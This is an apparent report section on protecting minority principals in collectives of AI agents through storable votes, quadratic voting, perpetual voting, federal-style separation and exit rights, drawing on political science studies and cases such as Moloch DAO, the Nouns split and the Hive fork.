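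The same problem would arise if three principals held B's three offices and could agree to proposals for the whole group. Each loses 16 if all ten proposals pass, so A could win them over by paying a little more than 48 in total. A would keep about 552 of its gain of 600, while B's other 27 members would lose 432 in total. A would pay even less than it would for the eight votes required by the Nigerian-style rule.

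B's members could make such a deal harder by rotating the offices, keeping the power to recall an officeholder at any time, or voting among themselves before the group gives its consent. Public records of payments between principals would also help, though they would miss favours such as a better place in next month's queue. B's members would need independent agents to read those records, since the officeholders' own agents have little reason to report such payments.

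### When an officeholder leaves

Northern Ireland has two rules for a party that refuses office. If it declines an ordinary ministry, the post passes to the next party in line under the d'Hondt method. In 2016 two parties chose opposition, and the executive formed without them. But if the party entitled to one of the two first ministers' posts refuses it, no executive can form.

Agents can leave office faster than politicians, and sometimes by accident when a server fails. A collective could therefore offer an empty office to another principal on the same list after a few hours, and to the next list only if nobody on the first list accepts. The original group should be able to reclaim the office at the next allocation. The group could then walk out in protest without stopping everyone else, and it would not lose its share of the offices because of a technical fault.

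## Voting rules that let minorities win what matters most to them

Someone usually has to decide which groups should get offices and vetoes. Some voting rules instead protect a permanent minority while treating all principals alike. They do this by linking decisions that majority rule keeps separate. Storable votes and quadratic voting let principals put more weight on the proposals they care about most. Perpetual voting gives more weight to principals who have lost earlier votes.

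### Storable votes

The economist Alessandra Casella proposed storable votes in 2005. Each voter gets a stock of votes for a series of yes-or-no decisions and can cast several on one decision by casting fewer on others. The side with more votes wins each decision. In some versions, voters must cast one regular vote on every decision and can save only their bonus votes.

Suppose each principal in the running example gets ten votes to divide among the ten proposals, so A has 600 votes and B has 300. If A casts 60 on each proposal, B can cast 100 against each of the three that would hurt it most and block them. The other seven pass, for a total of 210, the same result as giving B three vetoes.

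A can prevent this if it knows B's plan. It can put 101 votes on each of the three proposals, which uses 303 and leaves 297 for the other seven, where B has none. But B can also change its plan and block six of those seven ordinary proposals instead, because A's 297 votes come to 42 or 43 on each.

| A's votes | B's votes | Proposals that pass | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
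| 60 on each | 100 on each high-stakes one | Seven ordinary | +420 | −210 | +210 |
| 101 on each high-stakes one, the rest spread evenly | 100 on each high-stakes one | All ten | +600 | −480 | +120 |
| 101 on each high-stakes one, the rest spread evenly | 43 or 44 on each of six ordinary ones | Three high-stakes, one ordinary | +240 | −300 | −60 |

In the last row, B does better than under majority rule, but the total is negative because B has blocked six proposals that would have helped A more than they hurt B. Storable votes give the best total only if each side votes according to its stakes, and here both sides have reasons to vote differently.

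### Hiding votes from a coordinated majority

Game theorists call this contest a Colonel Blotto game, after a puzzle about commanders who divide their troops among battlefields. *Democracy for Polarized Committees* (Casella, Laslier and Macé, 2017) applies it to a permanent minority for which all proposals matter equally. The minority should give up on some proposals, chosen at random, and put unpredictable numbers of votes on the rest. If both groups coordinate perfectly and votes are finely divisible, a minority of m members facing a majority of M wins m/(2M) of the proposals on average. A minority of 30 facing a majority of 60 would win an average of a quarter of the proposals.

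The majority can be certain of winning everything only if it has more members than the minority has votes. In the running example, A would need more than 300 members.

Casella and colleagues tested the theory with students who each distributed four balls among four urns. The side with more balls in an urn won it. Minorities of one against two, two against three and two against four won between 24% and 33% of the urns, close to the predictions. Letting each side plan in a private chat made little difference. Nearly all the minority members put their balls in only one or two urns. The researchers calculated that even if the majority had responded as well as possible to the minority's usual play, the minority would still have won 16% to 28% of the urns.

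Coordination alone therefore does not let a majority defeat storable votes, because the majority must also predict where the minority will concentrate its votes. But all the urns were worth the same, so the minority lost nothing by choosing among them at random. B, by contrast, has much more at stake on three of its ten proposals. If A knows which three, B must either vote predictably or use some of its votes on proposals that matter less.

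### Tests with unequal stakes

*Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2008) reports an experiment in which stakes varied and neither side knew the other's. Students voted on two proposals in a row, with one regular vote on each and two bonus votes to use on either. Most committees had three majority members and two minority members. In some sessions, every member of a group had the same stake in a proposal, and in others each member's stake was drawn separately.

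The table gives results for the committees of five, except that the last row's efficiency figure for separate stakes also includes one session with committees of nine. Efficiency is the share of the possible gain over deciding at random.

| Result | Separate stakes | Shared stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions the minority won | About 15% | 22% to 26% |
| Minority member's earnings as a share of a majority member's | 16% to 20% | 32% to 44% |
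| Efficiency compared with majority rule | −10 points | +2 points |

Under majority rule, the minority would have lost every vote and earned nothing. The minority did better when its members had shared stakes, because they then wanted to save their votes for the same proposal. The theoretical prediction in that case was an efficiency gain of 7 points, so the evidence that storable votes help the minority is stronger than the evidence that they raise total earnings.

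The minority also cannot be too small. In this two-proposal version, a coordinated majority can put 2M votes on each proposal, while the minority can put at most 3m on one. The majority therefore always wins if it is more than one and a half times the minority's size, and B, at half A's size, would win nothing. Linking more proposals helps because it gives a small group more votes to shift onto one proposal, but voters must decide how many votes to save before they know what will come up later.

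Casella and colleagues also point out that if everyone spreads their votes evenly, the minority loses every time, and often no single member can change this by acting alone. Agents in a minority could avoid this by agreeing on how to cast their votes. Trading votes with the majority would not help, since the majority already wins everything and has no use for the minority's votes.

For *Protecting Minorities in Large Binary Elections*, Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2010) surveyed student voters at Columbia University in 2006. The students rated how much they cared about several two-candidate contests and said where they would have cast one bonus vote. The researchers simulated many elections by repeatedly sampling voters from the 778 usable responses. When a minority felt particularly strongly, it won at least one contest 15% to 30% of the time, and in 85% to 95% of those cases the total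 benefit rose. However, the bonus vote was hypothetical, and the outnumbered students were not a permanent minority.

The nearest rule in regular use is cumulative voting, which lets voters put several votes on one candidate when electing several representatives. Some American companies and local governments use it, and courts have recommended it where minorities lacked fair representation. A minority can win a seat this way, but its representative may then lose every vote in the elected body.

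### Quadratic voting

Under storable votes, the tenth vote on a proposal uses no more of a voter's budget than the first. Under quadratic voting, each additional vote uses more credits than the last. Casting v votes uses v² credits, so one vote uses 1 credit, two use 4 and three use 9. In *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl (2014) analysed a version in which people buy votes with money for a single decision.

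Charging v² for v votes leads people to buy votes in proportion to their stakes. Suppose a voter gains u if the preferred side wins, and each additional vote has a small chance q of changing the result. An additional vote is then worth qu. At v votes, the marginal price of a vote is 2v, so the voter buys until 2v = qu, which gives v = qu/2. The side with the larger total stake therefore wins.

This argument assumes that q is the same for everyone. Lalley and Weyl show that this is not exactly true when voters respond to each other, but prove that, under their assumptions, the rule still approaches full efficiency as the electorate grows.

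In the running example, suppose each member of A buys one vote on every proposal, while each member of B buys one vote on each ordinary proposal and three votes on each high-stakes proposal. This in effect weights each vote by the voter's stake, so only the three high-stakes proposals fail and the total is 210.

Buying votes with money gives richer principals more influence, so many versions give everyone the same budget of credits, which they can use only for voting. Equal budgets can change the result. With 100 credits for ten proposals, a member of A would spend 10 on each and get √10, or about 3.2, votes. A member of B who voted in proportion to the stakes would get about 1.7 votes on each ordinary proposal and 5.1 on each high-stakes one, which is not enough for B to win the high-stakes proposals.

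| How principals vote | Votes on a high-stakes proposal, A to B | High-stakes proposals B blocks | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy votes at a common price, in proportion to stakes | 60 to 90 | Three | −210 | +210 |
| Spend 100 credits each, in proportion to stakes | 190 to 154 | None | −480 | +120 |
| Same, but B spends all its credits on two proposals | 190 to 212 | Two | −300 | +180 |

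Equal budgets show which proposals a principal cares about most, but not whether it has more at stake overall than another principal. This avoids having to make difficult comparisons of stakes between people, but B's members get no extra credits for their larger losses. Storable votes also use equal budgets, but they let B concentrate its votes without a penalty. They may therefore protect a small group with a few vital interests better than quadratic voting with equal credits.

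### Collusion under quadratic voting

The formula v = qu/2 assumes that each principal considers only its own gain. If A's agents act as a bloc, each additional vote benefits 60 members, so each agent buys 60 times as many votes. B's agents would buy 30 times as many. On a high-stakes proposal, the ratio of A's votes to B's is then 60 × 60 × 1 to 30 × 30 × 3, or 3,600 to 2,700, and A wins. To win, B's members need more than twice as much at stake as A's members when principals act separately, and more than four times as much when both groups act as blocs.

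Splitting votes among several voters also reduces the number of credits required. One voter uses 100 credits to cast ten votes, while ten voters casting one each use only 10 in total. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) calls collusion the rule's most worrying disadvantage. Anyone who can register Sybil identities gets the same reduction without a partner.

*Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) considers two delegates who favour different projects under quadratic voting. If each spends 100 credits on its own favourite, each project gets 10 votes. If they agree to split their credits equally between the two projects, each project gets about 14. Replacing delegates frequently makes such deals less likely, because neither delegate can count on a future favour. This remedy would be hard to apply to agents whose principals remain the same.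 *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (2021) argues that collusion seems impossible to avoid in voting generally.

Principals who don't care about the outcome make such deals easier. C's ten members have no use for their credits. If B spends all its credits on the three high-stakes proposals, it gets 173 votes on each, short of A's 190. C could add 58 votes to each, enough for B to win all three, but A could also offer C a favour. As with a two-thirds threshold, the result may depend on who makes C the better offer.

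### Trials of quadratic voting

In 2019, Democratic members of Colorado's House of Representatives each received 100 tokens to rank spending bills by quadratic voting. The ranking was advisory and all the voters belonged to the same party, so the vote did not test whether the rule protects a minority from a hostile majority. Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, divides matching grants with a related formula and has had to screen out donors with multiple accounts.

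Casella and Sanchez make a more systematic comparison in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*. In 2016 they asked 647 Californians to vote on four proposals then being prepared for the state ballot. Half could add one bonus vote to a proposal of their choice. The others used a simplified quadratic rule, which let them cast four votes of weight 1, three of weight 1.2, two of weight 1.5 or one of weight 2, each on a different proposal.

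Neither rule changed any of the four results, so Casella and Sanchez simulated 10,000 electorates by drawing repeatedly from the responses. With both groups combined and voters following modelled strategies, they found:

| Result | Majority rule | Storable votes | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electorates in which a minority won at least once | 0% | 18% | 34% |
| Share of possible gain over random decisions | 89% | 94% | 97% |
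| Electorates with a minority win that lowered the total | – | 14% | 13% |

The percentages in the last row are shares of the electorates in which a minority won. The differences in total gain were not statistically significant. When the simulations used people's actual choices, minority wins lowered the total more often, in 28% of cases for storable votes and 36% for quadratic voting. Voters chose heavy votes too often, with 40% picking the single heaviest one when theory recommended it for 24%.

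### Proportional rules for repeated decisions

Perpetual voting needs no budgets or statements about stakes. Voters say which options they approve of, and the rule takes account of who won earlier decisions. Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, describe several such rules. One of them, Perpetual Consensus, works like this:

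1. Every voter starts with a weight of 1.
2. The option whose supporters have the largest total weight wins. Weights of zero or less do not count.
3. Every voter's weight rises by 1.
4. The winning supporters whose weights counted then pay a total equal to the number of voters, in equal shares.

The table shows the rule applied to A and B, without C. The rule charges the winners of each decision 90 in total, which is 1.5 per member if A wins or 3 per member if B wins.

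| Proposal | Weight of each A member | Weight of each B member | Total weight, A to B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 60 to 30 | Passes |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 30 to 60 | Fails |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 90 to 0 | Passes |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 60 to 30 | Passes |

The weights return to their starting values by the fourth proposal, so B wins one decision in three, blocking the second, fifth and eighth proposals.

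Another rule adapts a method that Lars Edvard Phragmén proposed for Swedish elections in the 1890s. The supporters of each winning option share one unit of "load", and the rule picks the option whose supporters would end up with the lowest load. A's first win gives each of its members a load of 1/60, while a first win for B would give each of its members 1/30. As A's load builds up, B starts to win, and it again wins three of the ten decisions.

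Phragmén's rule satisfies a formal guarantee called proportional justified representation. Suppose n voters make T decisions, and in every round there is at least one option that all members of a group approve. If the group has at least ℓ × n/T members, at least ℓ of the decisions must each be approved by at least one member. B has 30 of 100 voters and there are ten decisions, so ℓ is 3. *Phragmén's Voting Methods and Justified Representation* (2021) proves the guarantee for elected committees. Peters, in *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*, gives the version for repeated decisions, in which a united 30% of voters is satisfied at least 30% of the time.

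The words "at least one member" make the guarantee weaker for groups that agree only partly, because different members may be satisfied in different rounds. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) gives an example with ten voters and ten rounds. A group large enough to claim six decisions gets a sequence in which each member approves of only five.

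The larger problem for B, whose members agree on everything, is that these rules count wins without regard to stakes. The total is 210 if the three high-stakes proposals happen to come second, fifth and eighth, but only 30 if B blocks three ordinary proposals instead. Averaged over all possible orders, B's loss falls from 480 to 336, but the total also falls, from 120 to 84.

The order may not be random either. A can see from the weights when B is due to win and then submit a decoy that B dislikes, as it could to use up a limited veto. B would win a third of the decisions, but all ten of A's real proposals could still pass. B can respond by abstaining when a decoy is harmless, because under Perpetual Consensus a voter who approves of nothing gains weight and has none deducted. Abstaining on minor proposals would work rather like storing votes.

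*Perpetual Voting* (2021) studies conditions that limit some of these problems. "Bounded dry spells" means every voter gets a satisfying result at regular intervals. "Independence of uncontroversial decisions" means unanimous decisions do not affect the others, so a majority cannot use up a minority's turn with a proposal that everyone supports.

### Tests with artificial voters

Shah and colleagues simulated a majority of 14 and a minority of 6 over 50 rounds. In some simulations, a statistical model voted in place of each absent member after learning from that member's earlier votes. Absences generally lengthened the waits between satisfying decisions, but with these stand-ins the results stayed close to those with full attendance until more than half the members were absent. Smaller minorities waited longer for a win. The voters were artificial and followed the same type of preference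 formula the stand-ins were built to learn, so real principals would probably be harder to represent.

Peters reports a test based on the Moral Machine, an online survey in which millions of people judged what a self-driving car should do in a crash. When models of the participants voted under proportional rules, the decisions reflected several points of view. A rule that added up ranking points favoured the majority, as did a single model trained on everyone's answers.

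No published experiment appears to have had language-model agents use storable or quadratic voting for rival principals. In the closest work, *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025), agents represented communities in a city but used approval and ranked-choice voting. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) discusses cumulative voting, but for agents working on a shared task.

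Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, designed a test of whether models can gain by voting insincerely. A model receives its preferences, everyone else's ballots and the voting rule, and a program checks every ballot the model could have cast. The paper covers five ordinary voting rules and reports no results for language models yet.

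### What agents would change

Agents should find these rules easier to use than people do. They can keep track of hundreds of votes, estimate how much harm a cut in computing time would do, and avoid putting too many votes on one proposal by mistake. But better calculation may not help minorities much, because the students with the urns won about as often as theory predicted even though many did not follow the ideal strategy.

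It may help the majority more. If A's agents run on the same model as B's, A could predict B's votes by giving its own copy B's known interests. B's agents should therefore use a random-number generator to decide which proposals to target, instead of relying on the model to be unpredictable. The collective could also gather all votes before revealing any, and keep each principal's remaining balance secret so that A can't see B saving up over a long series of votes and prepare for it.

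Agents can misreport their preferences in different ways under each rule. With an equal budget, an agent gains nothing by claiming that every proposal is vital, but it can still misstate which ones matter most. Under perpetual voting, an agent that expects its side to win can withhold its approval and keep its weight for later. Agents could do this routinely, because the same majority wins so often that safe wins are easy to predict.

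Peters raises the concern that language models voting on successive pieces of a text may start to side with the majority. A model that has lost many rounds may read the text so far as a sign that it should stop pressing its view. Nobody knows how large this effect is. It would be particularly harmful under perpetual voting, because a minority's growing weight is useless if its agents have begun to support the other side. A collective could reduce the risk by having each agent work from its principal's instructions in every round, without seeing earlier results.

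## Federalism, separate jurisdictions and exit

Under every voting rule discussed so far, one result binds all 100 principals, so B can gain only by blocking something that A wants. If the collective can divide a resource, A can apply its rule to its own part without binding B. Federalism is a protected division of decisions between a common body and separate units. Hale's *Divided We Stand* adopts a standard definition from the political scientist William Riker (1964), in which two levels of government rule the same land and people, each can act alone in at least one area, and that autonomy has some guarantee, even if only a statement in the constitution.

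Suppose the ten proposals in the running example are rules for a computing cluster, and the three high-stakes rules apply only to A's part of it. A keeps 40 of its 60 on each of these, because the other 20 came from covering the whole cluster. B loses nothing on them.

| Arrangement | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule, all ten apply to everyone | +600 | −480 | +120 |
| Seven ordinary rules apply to everyone, three fail | +420 | −210 | +210 |
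| Seven apply to everyone, three only to A | +540 | −210 | +330 |

The best total under any voting rule was 210, because voting could only pass or block a rule for everyone. Separation adds 120. If the collective could also split the seven ordinary rules on the same terms, the total would be 400 and B would lose nothing. But some matters need a common rule. For example, laboratories can divide a cluster's hours, but they may have to agree on one security policy for its network.

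### The decentralisation theorem

The economist Wallace Oates stated the general case for separation in 1972. His decentralisation theorem holds that letting each unit choose its own level of a public good is at least as efficient as any single level for everyone, and more efficient if the units want different levels. It has four conditions:

- No spillovers: what one unit provides affects only its own members.
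- No savings from scale: the good costs the same whether the centre or a unit provides it.
- Uniformity: the centre provides the same level everywhere.
- Efficient units: each unit chooses the level that is best for its own members as a whole.

Suppose A's 60 members want their offices at 22 degrees and B's 30 members want 18, and each person's discomfort is the square of the difference between the actual and preferred temperatures. If A sets 22 degrees for everyone, B's total discomfort is 30 × 16 = 480. The best single temperature, about 20.7 degrees, still leaves a total of 320 across both groups. With separate thermostats and no heat passing between the offices, discomfort falls to zero.

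The uniformity condition looks outdated for software. A central agent could easily set 22 degrees in one office and 18 in the other. But a majority that controls the agent may have no reason to allow this, and may want one rule because it gains from B's compliance. Separation among agents is therefore useful mainly because it takes the choice away from the majority, and less because a central agent might be unable to tailor its rules.

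The running example also breaks the condition on scale, since A loses 20 on each rule that it applies alone. Separation is still worthwhile because it saves B a loss of 90.

### When effects spill over

*Optimal fiscal federalism* describes Oates's approach as a balance between two inefficiencies: the uniformity of central provision and the spillovers that units ignore when they decide separately. Heat passing through a floor in a shared building is one such spillover. Similarly, A's jobs on a shared cluster may slow the network that B also uses.

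Suppose some share of B's original loss remains even when the three high-stakes rules formally apply only to A.

| Share of B's loss that remains | Group B, all ten rules | Total, all ten rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −210 | +330 |
| 20% | −264 | +276 |
| 50% | −345 | +195 |
| 80% | −426 | +114 |

A separate rule gives a better total than no rule only if less than 44% of B's loss remains, because A's gain of 40 must exceed what is left of B's loss of 90. If 80% remains, the total is even lower than under plain majority rule, because A has given up the savings from scale and B has gained little.

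B also has no vote on A's internal rules, however much their spillovers harm it. Under a common rule, B could at least use a veto or save its votes. A collective could address this by keeping only the spillover under common control. For instance, A would decide which jobs to run, while both groups would agree on a limit for network traffic.

More spillover does not always favour central control. *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* (2007) considers public spending that also benefits neighbouring regions. If regions deciding separately would spend more than the centre, larger spillovers can make separate decisions more attractive, because everyone gains more from the extra spending. This argument doesn't apply to B, because the spillover harms B.

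Schneider's *Constitutional agents for online governance* proposes a similar two-level structure for online communities. Each community on a platform could have an AI agent that runs it under a constitution the members write in ordinary language. The platform could impose its own constitution that limits what the communities' constitutions allow. The idea is untested, and it leaves open which matters should belong to which level.

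### Keeping the centre and the units within bounds

A federation can fail because the centre takes over the units' powers, or because the units stop contributing and leave. *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia* (de Figueiredo, McFaul and Weingast, 2007) points out that constraints against one failure tend to make the other more likely. For example, a centre that can fine units for not contributing can also fine units it wants to exploit.

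The political scientist Jenna Bednar adds that units may shift burdens onto each other. She argues in her 2008 book *The Robust Federation* that no single safeguard deals with all these problems, so a federation needs several that cover each other's weaknesses, including courts, political parties and voters who will punish either level of government for exceeding its powers.

de Figueiredo and Weingast (2005), in *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, ask when both levels will keep to the rules out of self-interest. Their starting point is why independent units need a centre at all. Suppose ten units can each pay 1 towards a common good, and every payment produces benefits of 2, shared equally. If all of them pay, each gets 2 and is ahead by 1. A unit that doesn't pay still gets 1.8 from the others' payments, so it gains an extra 0.8 in that round.

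If the others respond by never paying again, the shirker loses 1 in every later round. This threat keeps the units paying if they care enough about the future. Let d be the value of a gain in the next round relative to the same gain now. The threat works if d/(1 − d) is at least 0.8, so d must be at least 0.44. The general condition for n units and a benefit of b per payment is d ≥ (n − b)/(b(n − 1)). This condition becomes harder to meet as n grows, and a centre that detects and punishes shirking can then help.

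Agents that deal with each other every few seconds should put d close to 1, and they can check logs to see who has paid. They may therefore need less central policing than states do. But a payment can fail because a server is down, so a threat never to pay again is dangerous and the punishment should be temporary.

The centre can exploit a unit more when leaving is harder. Suppose membership is worth 100 to a unit, independence is worth 70, and the process of leaving would use up 20. The unit would end up with 50 if it left, so the centre can take up to 50 before it leaves. If the process used up nothing, the centre could take only 30. A permanent minority that stores all its data in the collective's own format may find it hard to leave, even though it never agreed to any barrier to exit.

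Some evidence suggests that balance matters. Anderson and Costa (2016), in *Survival of the Fittest*, analysed ethnic autonomy arrangements since 1945 and found that their internal structure affected their survival, after allowing for democracy and differences in wealth. They theorise that the more an arrangement favours either the centre or the autonomous region, the less likely it is to last.

In a collective of agents, the centre may be the program that schedules jobs and grants permissions. It could take over the units' powers through small changes, such as classifying more and more jobs as matters of common concern. The next section covers how to enforce limits on the centre's jurisdiction.

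### Federations drawn along group lines

A separate unit gives B control of its own affairs, but also accounts, officers and procedures that it could use to leave. Political scientists disagree about which effect is stronger in ethnofederal states, which draw regional borders around ethnic groups.

Philip Roeder, one of the sceptics, examines the origins of new states in his 2007 book *Where Nation-States Come From*. He counts about 86% of the states that became independent in the twentieth century as former "segment-states", which already had their own government within a larger state or empire. He argues that leaders can take control of a segment-state's institutions and use them to promote a separate nation. However, the figure includes many former colonies, and it does not show how likely a region with its own government is to leave, because it covers only states that became independent.

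Hale examined just under thirty ethnofederal states that had existed since the Second World War, counting only those with some democracy. He looked for a core ethnic region, which has either a majority of the country's people or a share at least 20 percentage points larger than the next region's. All seven federations that collapsed had one, and no federation without one collapsed. Hale gives three reasons why a core region is dangerous:

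- Its government can become a rival to the central government, because it already speaks for so many of the country's people.
- Smaller regions doubt the centre's promises, because the core region may be strong enough to make the centre break them.
- People in the core region can easily imagine it as a country without the others.

Russia was the core region of the Soviet Union, and Serbia was the core region of Yugoslavia, with 42% of the population to Croatia's 20%. The pattern is striking, but it rests on a small number of collapses. Five of the seven federations collapsed within about two years of first meeting Hale's test for democracy, and three of those five were communist states in the middle of a wider political upheaval. The shock of that transition may explain part of the result.

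In the running example, A has 60 of 100 members, so a single unit for A would be a core region. Hale's remedy would split it, perhaps into three units of 20, leaving B's unit of 30 as the largest. Splitting a core region works in states because several regional governments find it hard to act together. A's agents could coordinate across three units almost instantly, so the split would probably protect B much less than it would in a state.

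*Decentralization* (Brancati, 2006), a statistical analysis of thirty democracies from 1985 to 2000, finds that decentralisation reduces ethnic conflict directly, by giving groups control over their own affairs, but increases it indirectly, by encouraging parties that compete in only one region. Parties that seek votes from a single group can gain by taking more extreme positions than their rivals, although many regional parties do not want independence.

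*Territorial Autonomy in the Shadow of Conflict* (Cederman, Hug and colleagues, 2015) provides the broadest evidence. It tracks ethnic groups around the world year by year from 1946 to 2009 and records 136 outbreaks of armed conflict over territory.

| Group's position | Group-years | Outbreaks | Outbreaks per 1,000 group-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in central government, no autonomy | 6,291 | 3 | 0.5 |
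| Share in central government and autonomy | 1,635 | 10 | 6.1 |
| Autonomy only | 5,073 | 23 | 4.5 |
| Neither | 10,490 | 100 | 9.5 |

Groups with autonomy but no share in central government rebelled about half as often as groups with neither. Groups with both rebelled more often than groups with only a share in central government. Cederman and colleagues attribute this difference partly to groups with both living in larger and more diverse states.

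Their main finding is that autonomy's effect depends on its timing. With other factors held constant, their estimates imply that autonomy cuts the risk of a first conflict by about three quarters. Once a group has fought the government, the estimated reduction is only about a quarter and is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Autonomy combined with a share in central government reduced the risk of renewed conflict, although its effect was not clearly distinguishable from that of autonomy alone.

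Taking autonomy away was especially dangerous. Groups that had lost it within the previous two years were about six times as likely to rebel as otherwise similar groups. Cederman and colleagues mention Kosovo as an example, where Serbia ended autonomy around 1990 and open conflict followed some years later.

### Why the studies disagree

The disagreement is partly about what counts as failure. Czechoslovakia split peacefully at the end of 1992. Hale classifies this as a collapse, but it would not count as a failure in a study of armed conflict. If a collective of agents divided its budget and separated without a dispute, its principals might well regard that as a success.

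The studies also compare different kinds of cases. Roeder starts from new states, Hale compares whole federations, and Cederman and colleagues compare groups, including many that never fought. Work that concentrates on Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union can easily leave out the groups that autonomy kept peaceful.

A third difficulty, which also affects studies of power-sharing, is that governments often grant autonomy where they already expect conflict. To reduce this problem, Cederman and colleagues compared former British and French colonies, since large groups were more likely to have autonomy under Britain's less centralised rule. With this adjustment, the estimated benefit of autonomy grew. The comparison is helpful but not decisive, because group size and colonial history predicted autonomy only weakly.

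Anderson (2014), in *Ethnofederalism*, concludes that ethnofederal states since 1945 have succeeded more often than not. Anderson (2016), in *Ethnofederalism and the Management of Ethnic Conflict*, adds that failures generally came where no other institutions could plausibly have worked. Judging the alternatives takes some guesswork, but the point is fair, because we would expect an institution used in hard cases to fail more often than one used only in easy cases.

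The studies suggest that having its own unit gives a group less reason to fight, especially if it gets the unit early, but makes it easier for the group to leave. Only some of this applies to agents. Cederman and colleagues attribute the weakness of late autonomy to hatred, extremist factions and leftover weapons, which a dispute over computing time would not normally produce. The finding about leaving should apply better to agents, since a group whose agents already have their own budget and permissions can soon operate alone.

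### Minorities inside the new units

Borders rarely separate groups completely. Suppose one unit contains 50 members of A and 5 of B, and the other contains 10 of A and 25 of B. If each unit votes separately on the three high-stakes rules, the 25 members of B in the second unit avoid them. The five members of B in the first unit may still lose 16 each over the ten proposals, the same as under plain majority rule. The ten members of A in the second unit also become a new minority.

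*Territorial Autonomy and the Trade-Off between Civil and Communal Violence* (Juon, 2024) compares each region's dominant group with the other groups there, using data from 139 multi-ethnic countries from 1989 to 2019. For both dominant groups and local minorities, maximum autonomy was associated with about a 69% lower risk of violence against the central government than no autonomy.

Autonomy, however, had no clear overall effect on violence between groups in the same region. But where only one of the two groups had a share in central government, the risk of such violence was almost eight times as high at maximum autonomy as at none. The annual risk was still low in absolute terms, about a third of a percentage point higher than with no autonomy.

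A local majority may use its new powers to take more for itself. When prospectors found oil in Nigeria's Ondo state, the Ilaje-dominated government drew a map in 1998 that put the oil in Ilaje territory. Violence between the Ilaje and the Ijaw followed. Juon also used satellite images of lights at night as a rough measure of prosperity, and found that more autonomy was associated with brighter lights in the areas of dominant groups and dimmer lights in the areas of local minorities.

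Agents may be able to avoid much of this because their units need not have territory. A principal in the wrong unit could move its jobs to another queue, if the new unit has to accept it. The economist Charles Tiebout suggested in the 1950s that people could sort themselves among local governments in this way. Sorting works less well for a tenant who would have to move to another floor, or for a small laboratory that depends on a larger one in the same unit.

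The common body could guarantee a minimum, such as a fixed amount of computing time, to principals who cannot move. That guarantee would also give the common body a reason to intervene inside units, and it might start to take over their powers that way. Juon's results suggest giving both the local majority and the local minority a place in the common body as another safeguard.

### Leaving with a share of the assets

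An exit right lets a principal leave the collective altogether. Its value depends mainly on what the principal can take along. Moloch DAO, which began in 2019 to fund work on the Ethereum blockchain, lets a departing member exchange shares for the same proportion of the treasury. Its users call this "ragequitting". In the original version, it works as follows:

1. Members vote on a proposal for seven days, and a majority of the votes cast decides.
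2. If the proposal passes, it waits another seven days before taking effect.
3. Members who did not vote for it can leave during this time with their share of the money. Those who voted for it must stay until it has taken effect.
4. The software then carries out the proposal, unless so many members have left that fewer than a third of the shares remain.

Suppose the treasury holds 1,000 and each of the 100 principals has an equal share, worth 10. A votes to pay its own members 600. Without an exit right, B and C would lose 240, their 40% share of that payment. With an exit right, B's 30 members can leave with 300 and C's 10 members with 100, so A can only pay its members the 600 they already owned. Members who leave do not have to prove harm, and nobody has to decide in advance who belongs to a minority.

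Moloch's rule makes supporters stay, so they bear the result of their votes. This matters because in most DAOs, as Han and colleagues explain, the software fixes each holder's voting power when a proposal begins. Without such a rule, a holder could vote for a harmful proposal and sell the tokens before it takes effect.

An exit procedure can also be a security risk. The DAO, an early investment fund on Ethereum, let members split off with their money. In June 2016 an attacker used a flaw in that function to withdraw about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. Agents could find such flaws quickly, so a collective should test its exit code at least as carefully as its voting code.

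### The Nouns split

Nouns DAO showed what can happen when the right to leave is worth more than membership. It auctions one digital picture, called a Noun, each day and puts the money into a common treasury. Each Noun carries one vote on how to spend it. In 2023 the DAO added a right to split. Once the holders of 20% of the Nouns had signed up, others had a week to join them, and the group could then form a new DAO with its proportional share of the treasury.

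In September 2023 the holders of 472 Nouns, about 56% of the total, left for a new DAO. They took around 16,750 ether, worth some $27 million. Some objected to what they saw as wasteful spending. Others were traders who had noticed that each Noun was selling for less than its share of the treasury.

That share was about 35.5 ether per Noun. Someone who had bought one for 30 ether could gain 5.5 by leaving, whatever they thought of the DAO's decisions. The new DAO also let its members withdraw their money individually, and many did. Nobody can tell exactly how many people left in protest and how many for profit, because both groups took the same steps.

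The split did not take money from the holders who stayed, since each remaining Noun was still backed by about 35.5 ether. But the DAO lost more than half its funds, so it could no longer afford some large projects. Holders of most of the tokens left and a minority kept the original organisation, whereas exit is usually seen as a protection for the minority.

A departure fee would discourage traders. With a 10% fee, a departing holder would have received about 32 ether, so buying a Noun for 33 to leave would have lost money. But the fee would also make leaving more expensive for real dissenters, and a majority could take up to that amount from them before they would leave. A waiting period for new members seems better, since it stops people from joining just to withdraw while long-standing members keep their full right to leave. Shares that nobody can sell, as in the original Moloch, would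 prevent the trade entirely.

### Leaving by copying

People can sometimes leave a digital system without permission by making a copy of it. Steem is a blockchain that stores the posts and payments of a blogging platform. Token holders elect its 20 main operators, with votes in proportion to their tokens. In February 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought Steemit, the company behind the platform, along with its tokens, which made up roughly a fifth of the supply. Steemit had said it would not vote with these tokens, and the operators froze them in case Sun tried to.

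On 2 March, three cryptocurrency exchanges voted on Sun's side with tokens their customers had deposited. Together they replaced all 20 operators and reversed the freeze. Many of the most active users had lost control to a few large holders and had no right to withdraw a share of anything.

On 20 March they launched Hive, a copy of Steem that kept its posts and balances but left out the tokens of Steemit and of some accounts that had supported Sun's operators. Other account holders received Hive tokens and kept their Steem tokens. Several popular applications moved to Hive.

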